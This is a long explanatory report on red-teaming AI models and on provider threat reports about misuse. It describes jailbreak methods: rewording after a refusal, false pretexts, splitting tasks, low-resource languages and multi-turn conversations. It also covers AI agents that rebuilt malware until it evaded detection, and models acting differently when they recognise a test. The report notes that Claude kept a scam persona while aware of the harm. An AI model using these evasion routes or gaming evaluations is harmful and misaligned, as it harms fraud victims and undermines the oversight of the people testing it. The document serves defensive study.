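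An attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 sets and refined them with PAIR, a standard method that rewrites a prompt based on the target's response. The researchers kept the attacker and its settings the same throughout. They sent the prompts to five models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 22,500 attacks. After technical failures, 20,812 results were usable. Another model graded each response from 1 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

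| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly, at a middle level, in detail | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without examples, with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without definitions of harm, with definitions | 18.7%, 15.1% |

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the type of harm. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate (22.7%, against 20.7% for the broadest). For physical and autonomy harm, success fell as the instructions became more specific. Against GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model and one of the better-guarded targets, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% did when they named ricin. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a notorious poison triggers refusals, while a vague request leads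 the attacker to try things the safeguards don't detect. A lab that tests only for ricin could therefore overestimate how well its model resists attacks involving physical harm.

They suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may prompt the attacker or its target to refuse. They also suggest that a short instruction leaves the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and a long one supplies useful context, while a medium-length one may restrict the attacker without adding much help.

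These explanations are tentative. The researchers assigned the type of harm and the level of detail, but they only recorded whether each original template included examples or definitions. With five templates, anything else that distinguishes the ones with examples could account for the seven-point difference. All the attacks came from software, and human testers might respond to instructions differently. But the patterns appeared again when the researchers used a proprietary frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target. They had asked several other companies for permission to attack their closed models, but got no reply and did not attack them.

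The researchers fitted a statistical model to compare how much the instructions and the target model affected the results. Changing the type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model did so by about 1.31. If attacks succeed 15% of the time, those factors would raise the rate to about 18% and 19%, respectively. The choice of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. Both effects are modest, and the full statistical model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in whether an attack succeeded.

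Feffer and colleagues call coverage a design decision because a low count of failures may reflect the testers' instructions as much as the model. The experiment only partly supports this, since it measured how often attacks succeeded and not how many different harms they uncovered. The stronger argument is that testers told to look for one harm have little reason to report another.

Feffer and colleagues want labs to publish their instructions with their results, or at least describe them along the 13 dimensions if the full text would help attackers. Without this information, a reader who sees a lower attack success rate in a new system card can't tell whether the model improved or the lab changed what it asked testers to do.

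### What a result can prove

A single successful attack proves that a system can fail in a particular way under particular conditions. It doesn't show how often the failure happens or whether a real attacker would find it.

Failed attacks prove less than successful ones. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts of the same kind and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of that outcome would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But a service that receives a million such attempts could still produce up to 10,000 harmful answers, and the calculation covers only attempts like the ones the testers made.

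Comparisons between an old model and a new one can also mislead. If two models each fail on 5% of requests, independently of each other, a test built entirely from requests the old model failed on will give it 0% and the new one about 95%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem. It used attacking models to write prompts that would jailbreak its earlier models, and says those models' lower scores on the prompts are to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of GPT-6 Astra's training, which helps to show that the new model hadn't merely learned to resist one attacker. The simulation with 54,000 internal coding tasks is less open to the objection because the tasks came from the company's own use. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

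The results also depend on which parts of the system the lab tested. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the main model without the filters it uses in production, so the results probably overstate how easily an ordinary user could get harmful help. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what the public will encounter. In its tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it handled them better with the safety instructions Anthropic adds on its own website. A business that builds a product on the model without similar instructions may not get the same protection.

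Finally, a model may behave well because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what Anthropic reported about this for Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model scored the evidence in each transcript of an automated audit. The judge found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it made the model more careful, the audit would understate how often Mythos 5.2 misbehaves with real users.

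## What attackers did, according to the providers' threat reports

Threat reports show some of what attackers actually did, which testers have to guess at before a release. The most detailed recent one, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Seven areas of misuse

Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas of harm. One is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic objects when rivals use it secretly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

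Many of the actors reached Claude through an API key, a secret code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. Some stole keys, and others went through resellers, who open accounts in bulk under false identities and pass on requests from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

| Area | Who acted | What Claude did for them | Main routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Russian spies, criminal groups, Chinese students, a French-speaking activist | Searched for weaknesses, wrote malware, ran break-ins, sorted stolen data | Stolen keys, automated workflows |
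| Influence operations | State media staff, propaganda offices, advertising and technology firms, party supporters | Wrote articles and posts, built software to run fake accounts | Plain requests, milder wording after a refusal |
| Surveillance | Security agencies and contractors in China, Iran and Mali, a commercial vendor | Built monitoring systems, profiled dissidents, translated | Plain requests, milder wording, work split into harmless-looking pieces |
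| Conventional weapons | Groups in Yemen, Russia and China | Wrote guidance and targeting software, drafted purchasing letters | False identities, work split across sessions |
| Biological misuse | Researchers, several in state-backed programmes | Planned studies, analysed data, drafted grant applications | Resold access, plain scientific requests |
| Scams and fraud | A Chinese app studio | Played dating partners | Resold access, instructions resembling an ordinary companion app |
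| Distillation | Seven Chinese AI labs | Supplied answers and reasoning for training rival models | Fake accounts, resold access, jailbreaks that exposed its reasoning |

Attackers often got what they wanted with plain requests. One person in Kenya asked for political posts in batches of exactly 50, written to look like spontaneous comments, and used the same template to advertise shops. A procurement manager in Moscow had Claude draft price enquiries in three languages as part of a scheme to get European goods into Russia through middlemen. Anthropic concedes that such work is hard to spot because each request looks ordinary.

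When Claude refused, some actors asked again in milder words. Claude classified one document for a Malaysian election-manipulation platform as political defamation, so the operators negotiated a blander version and kept building the platform. After Claude refused a request from a user linked to China's local security services, the user rephrased it and got guidance that named ten private citizens for the state to control. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less well once the developer split the job into small web-development tasks.

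These were jailbreaks, though very simple ones. The most systematic search for jailbreaks came from an AI lab that wanted Claude's reasoning for training. Much as a red team would, the lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

A dating-app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026 on apps that advertised human partners. The studio told the personas never to admit that they were automated, but its instructions otherwise resembled the setup for an ordinary role-play app, so it hardly needed a jailbreak. Some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character.

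### The espionage group

Anthropic calls its main espionage case GTG-20006 and says the evidence fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. At least one operator spoke Russian. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make military drones.

The group used Claude at every stage. Claude gathered public information to build lists of targets, registered internet domains and set up the servers that sent fraudulent emails. After a victim let the attackers in, it ran commands on the victim's systems, collected passwords and looked for ways into the rest of the network. It then helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group took mail from at least eight organisations. It also copied more than 300,000 national identity records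 in a separate break-in at a North African government agency.

The group's method of hiding its malware matters most for testers. When a security company identifies a piece of malware and teaches its customers' computers to recognise it, the attackers normally lose time rewriting it. GTG-20006 automated most of that work. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its tools, then changed and rebuilt any that were recognised until the products no longer detected them. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

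Anthropic doesn't explain how the group got these requests past Claude's safeguards or how often Claude refused. It has a good reason to withhold these details, since they could help imitators. But without them, testers at other labs learn only what the attackers wanted and have to work out for themselves which approaches might succeed.

### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude. One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. These passwords and keys, along with stolen credentials for the code-sharing site GitHub, gave the affiliate access in most of its confirmed breaches.

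Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

The affiliates also stole AI keys from the companies they broke into, and used one for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued their attack on a nonprofit and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards. The stolen key gave them computing at someone else's expense and made their activity look like the owner's.

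Three weeks is a long time when a break-in can take a few hours. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and never got into Anthropic's own. But Anthropic's model still did the work, and either Anthropic or the customer could have noticed the sudden, large change in how the key was used. A business that discovers strangers using its key will complain, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to find thefts quickly. The French retailer may not have been a customer, in which case Anthropic had less commercial reason to protect it.

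One attacker claimed to have collected bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. The payments supposedly came through HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for companies, but the attacker's word is the only evidence for them.

### Why the strongest models hardly appear

Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but, apart from one distillation case, none involving Fable or Mythos, its most capable class. Stronger safeguards may explain the difference, and two cases support this explanation. The Chinese lab Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on the older Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because filters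 blocked the work on stronger models.

Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos, probably partly because the general public can't use it. Some attackers do want access to restricted models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

Timing is a third explanation. Fable 5 came out partway through the period and Fable 5.1 came out after it ended, so operations set up before Fable 5's release were built on other models. Many actors also didn't need a stronger model. For example, the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Android malware that used one of Google's lightweight models to work out where to tap on a victim's screen.

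Anthropic describes about 36 cases of misuse other than distillation, and the absence of Fable from them may mean little. Suppose, as a rough model, that Fable handled 5% of all requests during the period and that each case had the same chance of involving it. The probability that none did would be 0.95<sup>36</sup>, or about 16%, even if Fable's safeguards deterred nobody. If Fable handled 10% of requests, the probability would be about 2%. Anthropic doesn't give the real share, and its cases aren't a random sample.

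Fable's extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity can explain why Zhipu gave up, but not why Anthropic found nobody using Fable to write propaganda. An attacker who fails with Fable can also go back to an older model for as long as Anthropic sells it.

### Scams, propaganda and hacking at other providers

OpenAI gives more space to ordinary crime. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements that directed men to a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then took over on the messaging app Telegram, where they used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing victims to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers also used ChatGPT to write daily reports listing how much they hoped to extract from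 each victim in a final payment. Their messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

Another network, probably also in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses for a fee, and it used OpenAI's models to make a fake New York bar membership card. A careful model might refuse to make the card, but the scammers mostly asked for translations and for replies in American English, which millions of honest users also want.

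A refusal doesn't necessarily stop an operation. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused, which testers would have recorded as a success. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The campaign seems to have achieved little, and its YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each.

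The quality of the writing may not matter much in such campaigns. OpenAI traced six posts that a Russian-linked network had generated with a single prompt. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, a difference that matched the accounts' follower counts. In October OpenAI banned accounts behind another Russian campaign, which ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of the centre's published work was original research by local staff who apparently didn't know who employed them, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). A test of how persuasively a model writes wouldn't measure much of what made these operations work or fail.

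Google's cases give the clearest examples of false pretexts. The February edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how APT31, a Chinese hacking group, told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out a testing tool, and asked for help analysing weaknesses in specific American targets. By May, Google had also found criminals who had almost certainly used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google doesn't believe they used Gemini. If Google is right, testing Gemini would not have stopped them.

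Attackers' methods also changed quickly. In February, Google described hackers as only beginning to take an interest in agents. Google announced in the title of the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". A test plan based on the February edition would have been out of date within the year.

### The languages attackers used

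The actors generally worked in their own languages and asked for output in the languages their targets read.

| Operation | Source | Language the actors used | Language of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Anthropic | Chinese | Syrian Arabic |
| Iranian state propaganda | Anthropic | Not stated | Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish, English |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | Not stated | Bengali |
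| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Anthropic | Not stated | About 20 languages |
| Dating scam | OpenAI | Chinese, Indonesian | Indonesian |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI | Russian, English | Argentinian Spanish |
| Fake consulting firm approaching US officials | OpenAI | Chinese | English |

None of the three providers describes anyone choosing a language because its safeguards were weaker. The closest cases involve distillation. One entity obtained Claude's hidden reasoning by asking it to "translate" that reasoning into various languages. Google stopped a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that told Gemini to reason in the user's language, but Google thinks the aim was to copy Gemini's abilities in languages other than English.

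The lack of such cases could mean that attackers don't need the trick, since a simple rewording often works, or that providers miss it in languages they monitor poorly. The Bangladeshi operator wrote in Bengali because the intended audience read it. People can therefore suffer from weak safeguards in their language even if no attacker chooses it to evade those safeguards.

### What the providers don't see or don't publish

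Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. It describes ten surveillance cases, nine influence operations and one scam. These counts don't show that scams are rare, because a fraud that uses no new technique, like the dating-app studio's, has to be very large to count as notable.

Providers can also report only what they detect. Several of the investigations began with tips from outsiders. Anthropic learned of a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and of the one in Kenya from OpenAI. A provider can't observe an operation after it moves elsewhere. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

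Commercial interests may influence what providers choose to publish. Distillation mainly hurts the lab whose model is copied, and Anthropic covers it at length, with figures such as the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba between May and July. Google says distillation doesn't typically endanger ordinary users, but Anthropic says a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Three US federal agencies also accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the week of Anthropic's report, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

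OpenAI and Google have their own interests in what they report. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI has obvious reasons to dislike that complaint, though it called the underlying debate legitimate. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) summarises the November findings and promotes Google's own security product. The space a threat gets is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, although these interests don't make the cases false.

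### What a test before release could have caught

Testers could have caught the rewordings, the false identities and the requests to translate hidden reasoning by testing the model alone. They would only have needed to keep going after the first refusal, as the attackers did. They could also have imitated the dating-app studio by giving the model the studio's instructions and then playing a user in distress. To find out whether a model would keep rebuilding malware until the malware escaped detection, they would have to give the model tools and let it run for a long time.

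Splitting work across sessions is harder to test. One small task doesn't reveal that it is part of a missile project, so testers would have to attempt the whole project and check whether the provider's monitoring links the tasks. Plain requests for social media posts or price enquiries are harder still to test, because honest customers make the same requests and a test would find nothing to fix.

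Stolen keys and resold access are failures of the service. A lab could test for them by giving a red team a customer's key, with the customer's consent, and measuring how long the misuse goes unnoticed. It can run this test at any time, without a new model.

Some attacks use more than one company's models. The developer of a platform for biologists programmed it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code after the developer described the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals. No test of Claude's refusals could have stopped those requests from reaching the other model, but a test might have shown that Claude would help build the system that sent them there.

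## Why biological misuse is better defended than other harmful requests

Filters blocked a bird-flu researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models, while dating scammers got much of the help they wanted from ChatGPT by asking for translations. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap when it tested one model. Its experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for another kind of harmful request.

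The timings come from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The report doesn't name the models or the companies that developed them.

| What the institute compared | Faster to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
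| Two kinds of request, same model | Non-biological misuse, 10 minutes | Biological misuse, 5 hours | 30 |
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | Earlier model, 10 minutes | Later model, over 7 hours | Over 40 |
| Two providers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Open and closed models | Open weights, 20 minutes | Closed weights, 5 hours | 15 |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily train away its refusals and switch off any filters around it. The developer can't restore those safeguards on a copy it doesn't host.

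### What the hours measure

In these tests, an expert acting as the attacker searches for a universal jailbreak until one reliably gets forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. On the earlier of the two models released six months apart, the expert's attack used a weakness that was already public and worked 98% of the time. The later model required a new and more complex attack, which worked 89% of the time. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than the expert.

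In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's red-teaming, Davies (2025) calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". Each figure in the table describes one search, so it doesn't show how much the time would vary between experts. The figures also depend on what other people have published. The ten-minute figure excludes the time someone else spent discovering the public weakness, and if the seven-hour attack leaked, the next person might need only minutes.

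The fortyfold rise may also understate how much safeguards improved between the two models. Davies says the institute's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time the defenders improved, so the later model probably faced a better-equipped attacker than the earlier one did.

A longer search doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths. The institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the answers could be wrong or too advanced for a novice to use. Seven hours is also a small part of a weapons project that takes trained scientists months. The delay matters more for someone working alone who has no skill at jailbreaking and may give up. A slow attack also gives the provider more failed attempts to notice. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can catch them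 before anyone uses them at scale.

### Investment or intelligence

More capable models were somewhat more robust to attack, but the trend was much too weak to explain a fortyfold change. Using data from a public contest in which people attacked AI agents, the institute compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

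The contest covered many kinds of malicious request to agents, so it is weak evidence about biology in particular. The comparison of five hours with ten minutes is better evidence, because the model, and therefore its general ability, was the same in both cases. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in defending against a narrow set of biological requests, with measures such as extra safety training and separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Greater ability can even make a model easier to misuse, because an attacker may be able to get harmful requests past a weaker monitoring model by writing them in a language or code that only the main model understands.

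Money is only part of the explanation. The institute points out that a category of requests with few harmless uses is also easier to block without getting in the way of ordinary customers. Anthropic took advantage of this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, sending most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, to an older model, Opus 4.8. It said it wanted to release Fable quickly and would accept overly broad safeguards for the time being.

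Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. It widened the block partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers and partly because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic's strongest models beat specialised protein models, even though it hadn't trained them for the task. Gene therapists need this skill, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

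All of Fable's classifiers together affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Biologists had good reason to be annoyed, but most paying customers would hardly have noticed. An equally broad block on requests that could help a fraudster would catch translations, sales emails and customer-service replies, which are much of what businesses pay for. Strong protection against biological misuse therefore loses fewer sales, and it is also easier to build.

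Safeguards against biological misuse still hinder scientists' work. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of what models refuse in biology, observes that many existing safeguards either refuse whole areas of the subject or let dangerous information through. Anthropic planned to give a small number of vetted researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards, which would reduce the problem for those it accepts.

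### Newer measurements

The AI Security Institute's published work for 2026 doesn't include a second trends report, but in February it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours will become a less useful measure if software can do more of the searching for jailbreaks.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures in dollars how hard it is to jailbreak a model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran 1,500 combinations of known attack methods against leading models in June and July, covering chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas. A random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278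 each. They found none for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for these two by random search, if one exists, would probably cost over $14,000.

Combinations chosen by an expert produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. This pattern is similar to the gap that the British institute found. It looks like the result of a repair aimed at biology, although the leaderboard can't show what the developer did.

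Automated graders decided which attacks had succeeded, and they were least reliable in biology. When people checked a sample of responses, they found that the graders had missed 33% of the successful biological attacks, compared with about 11% of the cyber ones. If these misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only 60%, below the 75% bar. Some attacks on Grok 4.3 still cleared the bar, and the same graders judged both versions, so the improvement is probably real, although the zero is less certain.

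*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. No model resisted completely. This is consistent with the leaderboard, because a model can fail in some conversations without having a weakness that works on most requests. Biological misuse is better defended only relative to other kinds of misuse, and the safeguards still fail.

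### What draws the money to biology

The labs' own risk thresholds probably explain part of the spending, because they give the labs a business reason to test for disasters. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes assessments meant to estimate when a model reaches the company's "High" threshold, and expert red-teamers who check whether the safeguards work. Elsewhere OpenAI refers to its "large-scale investments" in safeguards against biological misuse. The British institute tests these safeguards continuously instead of only before a launch.

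Spending on cybersecurity has followed a similar course as models have become better at hacking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenses against biological misuse may therefore be ahead partly because it was one of the first dangers that required labs to build strong safeguards.

Legislators have chosen similar priorities. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incidents it covers include expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published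 in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to always assess the risks from the same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, and to look for other risks on a similar scale.

California's definition can exclude everyday harms even when the total damage is large. A fraud ring that takes $1,000 from each of two million people causes $2 billion in losses, twice the law's threshold, but the definition probably wouldn't cover them because they come from two million separate frauds. A lab could therefore comply fully with this law without testing how well its model refuses the ring's requests.

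Governments also influence testing through their own priorities. UKTN (2025) reported that the British institute dropped subjects such as bias and freedom of speech when it changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025. The fact-checking charity Full Fact objected. The institute now concentrates on cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, which The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) calls the most serious potential risks. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute shares its findings with AI companies and national security partners. Governments also buy AI systems, and FAR.AI suggests that they could require those systems to meet a minimum standard of safeguards.

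Anthropic's choice of classifiers for Fable 5 reflects both public danger and commercial interest. One set covers cybersecurity, another covers biology and chemistry, and a third is meant to stop rivals from copying the model through distillation. Anthropic's announcement mentions no comparable classifier for fraud.

### Rare disasters and daily crimes

The argument for concentrating on biology is that one successful attack could kill a very large number of people, and no later fix could undo that. Labs therefore can't wait to see what attackers do, as they might with scams. People outside the industry have also raised concerns. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

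An attacker can still use a weaker model. The British institute accepts that safeguards won't stop all misuse, because a dangerous ability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time. It argues that strong defences on the most capable models give governments and defenders time to prepare. Safeguards that take five hours to break on a closed model would help much less if those on an open model with the same ability took twenty minutes.

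The opposing argument is that labs and governments have put their best work into preventing an event that may never happen, while people lose savings every day to crimes that get less testing. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* states that "criminal misuse of advanced AI is already here" and mentions impersonation scams among other examples. The public measurements are also biased away from everyday harm. The institute's ten-minute figure covers one unnamed category of non-biological misuse, and FAR.AI tested no everyday harm apart from cyber threats.

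The AI Security Institute has also produced some evidence against this view. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports the institute's results from more than 20,000 tests on 14 models. The tests covered romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, each with three kinds of criminal, from people without technical skills to organised groups. Law-enforcement experts helped write the scoring rules. The institute rated 88.5% of responses low on whether a criminal could use them directly, and 67.5% low on whether they improved on a basic web search. Only 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised knowledge, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards.

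Labs have a good reason to spend less on preventing fraud if text models add so little to it, but the scores may understate what the models add. They suit crimes in which knowledge is scarce, as it is with biological weapons. A romance scammer usually knows how the scam works and is short of time, language skills and staff. ChatGPT saved the Cambodian dating scammers work on translation and paperwork, but neither score measures how many more victims a scammer can handle in a day with that help. The institute also left out voices, images and video, which matter a great deal in impersonation.

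### Figures that would settle it

The argument is about where the next hour of testing should go, which can't be decided from the total harm in each area. If an engineered outbreak would kill a million people, and each death is counted as a loss of $10 million, one outbreak would cost $10 trillion. Safeguards that cut its yearly probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would be worth about $9 billion a year, a very good return on almost any testing budget. The remaining risk would cost about $1 billion a year, so further work on biology could save no more than that.

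Now suppose that the same further effort, spent on fraud and hacking, would prevent 0.1% of the world's losses from cybercrime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* finds that estimates of those losses run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that security vendors may have commercial reasons to inflate theirs. If the true figure is $20 billion, the effort would save $20 million a year, and biology could still be the better choice. The savings would rise to $20 billion a year if losses were $20 trillion, and the lab should then work on fraud and hacking instead. All these numbers are invented except the range of cybercrime estimates, but they show that uncertainty about cybercrime losses alone could change which choice is better.

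The probabilities of a biological attack are even harder to estimate. They depend on how many people would attempt one, how much a model would improve their chances, and how many of them a safeguard would stop instead of sending to another model. Laboratory studies can help with the second question. The institute found that people without a scientific background who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet, but causing an outbreak takes much more than writing a protocol.

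The figures for everyday harm would be easier to collect. The institute could time several experts on each named harm, such as fraud or harassment, as well as on biology. Labs could publish the hours they spend on each and what the extra hours achieved. Labs also already investigate scam networks, so one could strengthen its fraud safeguards for a randomly chosen half of the suspicious accounts it is watching, then compare how many victims each half contacts over the next month.

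## Languages with little training data

Most public tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are in English, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), but attackers can write in any language the model can process. A safeguard that holds for five hours against an expert writing in English may fail much sooner in Hausa, and a lab won't know unless someone tests it. Hausa speakers also use these models for ordinary purposes and need safeguards that work for them.

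Researchers call Hausa a low-resource language, which means that little text in it is available for training models. A low-resource language can still have tens of millions of speakers.

### From single requests to long conversations

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported a simple attack on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The researchers translated harmful English requests into other languages before sending them. The attack worked nearly half the time in Zulu or Scots Gaelic, while the original English requests worked less than 1% of the time. Trying several low-resource languages for each request raised the success rate to about 79%. Hmong and Guarani worked less often than Zulu, largely because more of the answers were unclear.

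By 2026, simply translating a harmful request into a language with little training data had mostly stopped working on commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven of these models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. They machine-translated existing English attacks, translated the results back to check that the meaning had survived, and kept only the best, which left 47 single requests and 55 conversations. With single requests, only DeepSeek's model gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time in any language, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili.

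The conversations worked much better. They came from a collection in which people had led a model to a harmful answer over several messages. Marx and Dunaiski tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. They first had software send the translated messages in order, whatever the model replied. Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's answers.

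| Language | Share of a large public web archive | Harmful, software | Harmful, native speakers | Range between native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Not low-resource | 73% | 88% | 79–94% |
| Afrikaans | 0.0095% | 69% | 89% | 87–91% |
| Kiswahili | 0.0095% | 62% | 63% | One person |
| isiZulu | 0.0011% | 49% | 62% | 29–79% |
| isiXhosa | 0.0007% | 46% | 58% | 37–74% |

English was about as vulnerable as Afrikaans and more vulnerable than the other three languages, so the main weakness here was the long conversation. The test favored attacks in English, though, because the collection contained only conversations that had already worked in English. The software also got more irrelevant or garbled answers in isiZulu and isiXhosa, which suggests that bad translation had spoiled some of the attacks. The difference between the best and worst isiZulu testers was larger than the difference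 between any two languages. A lab that hired one isiZulu speaker could have concluded that its model was fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on whom it hired.

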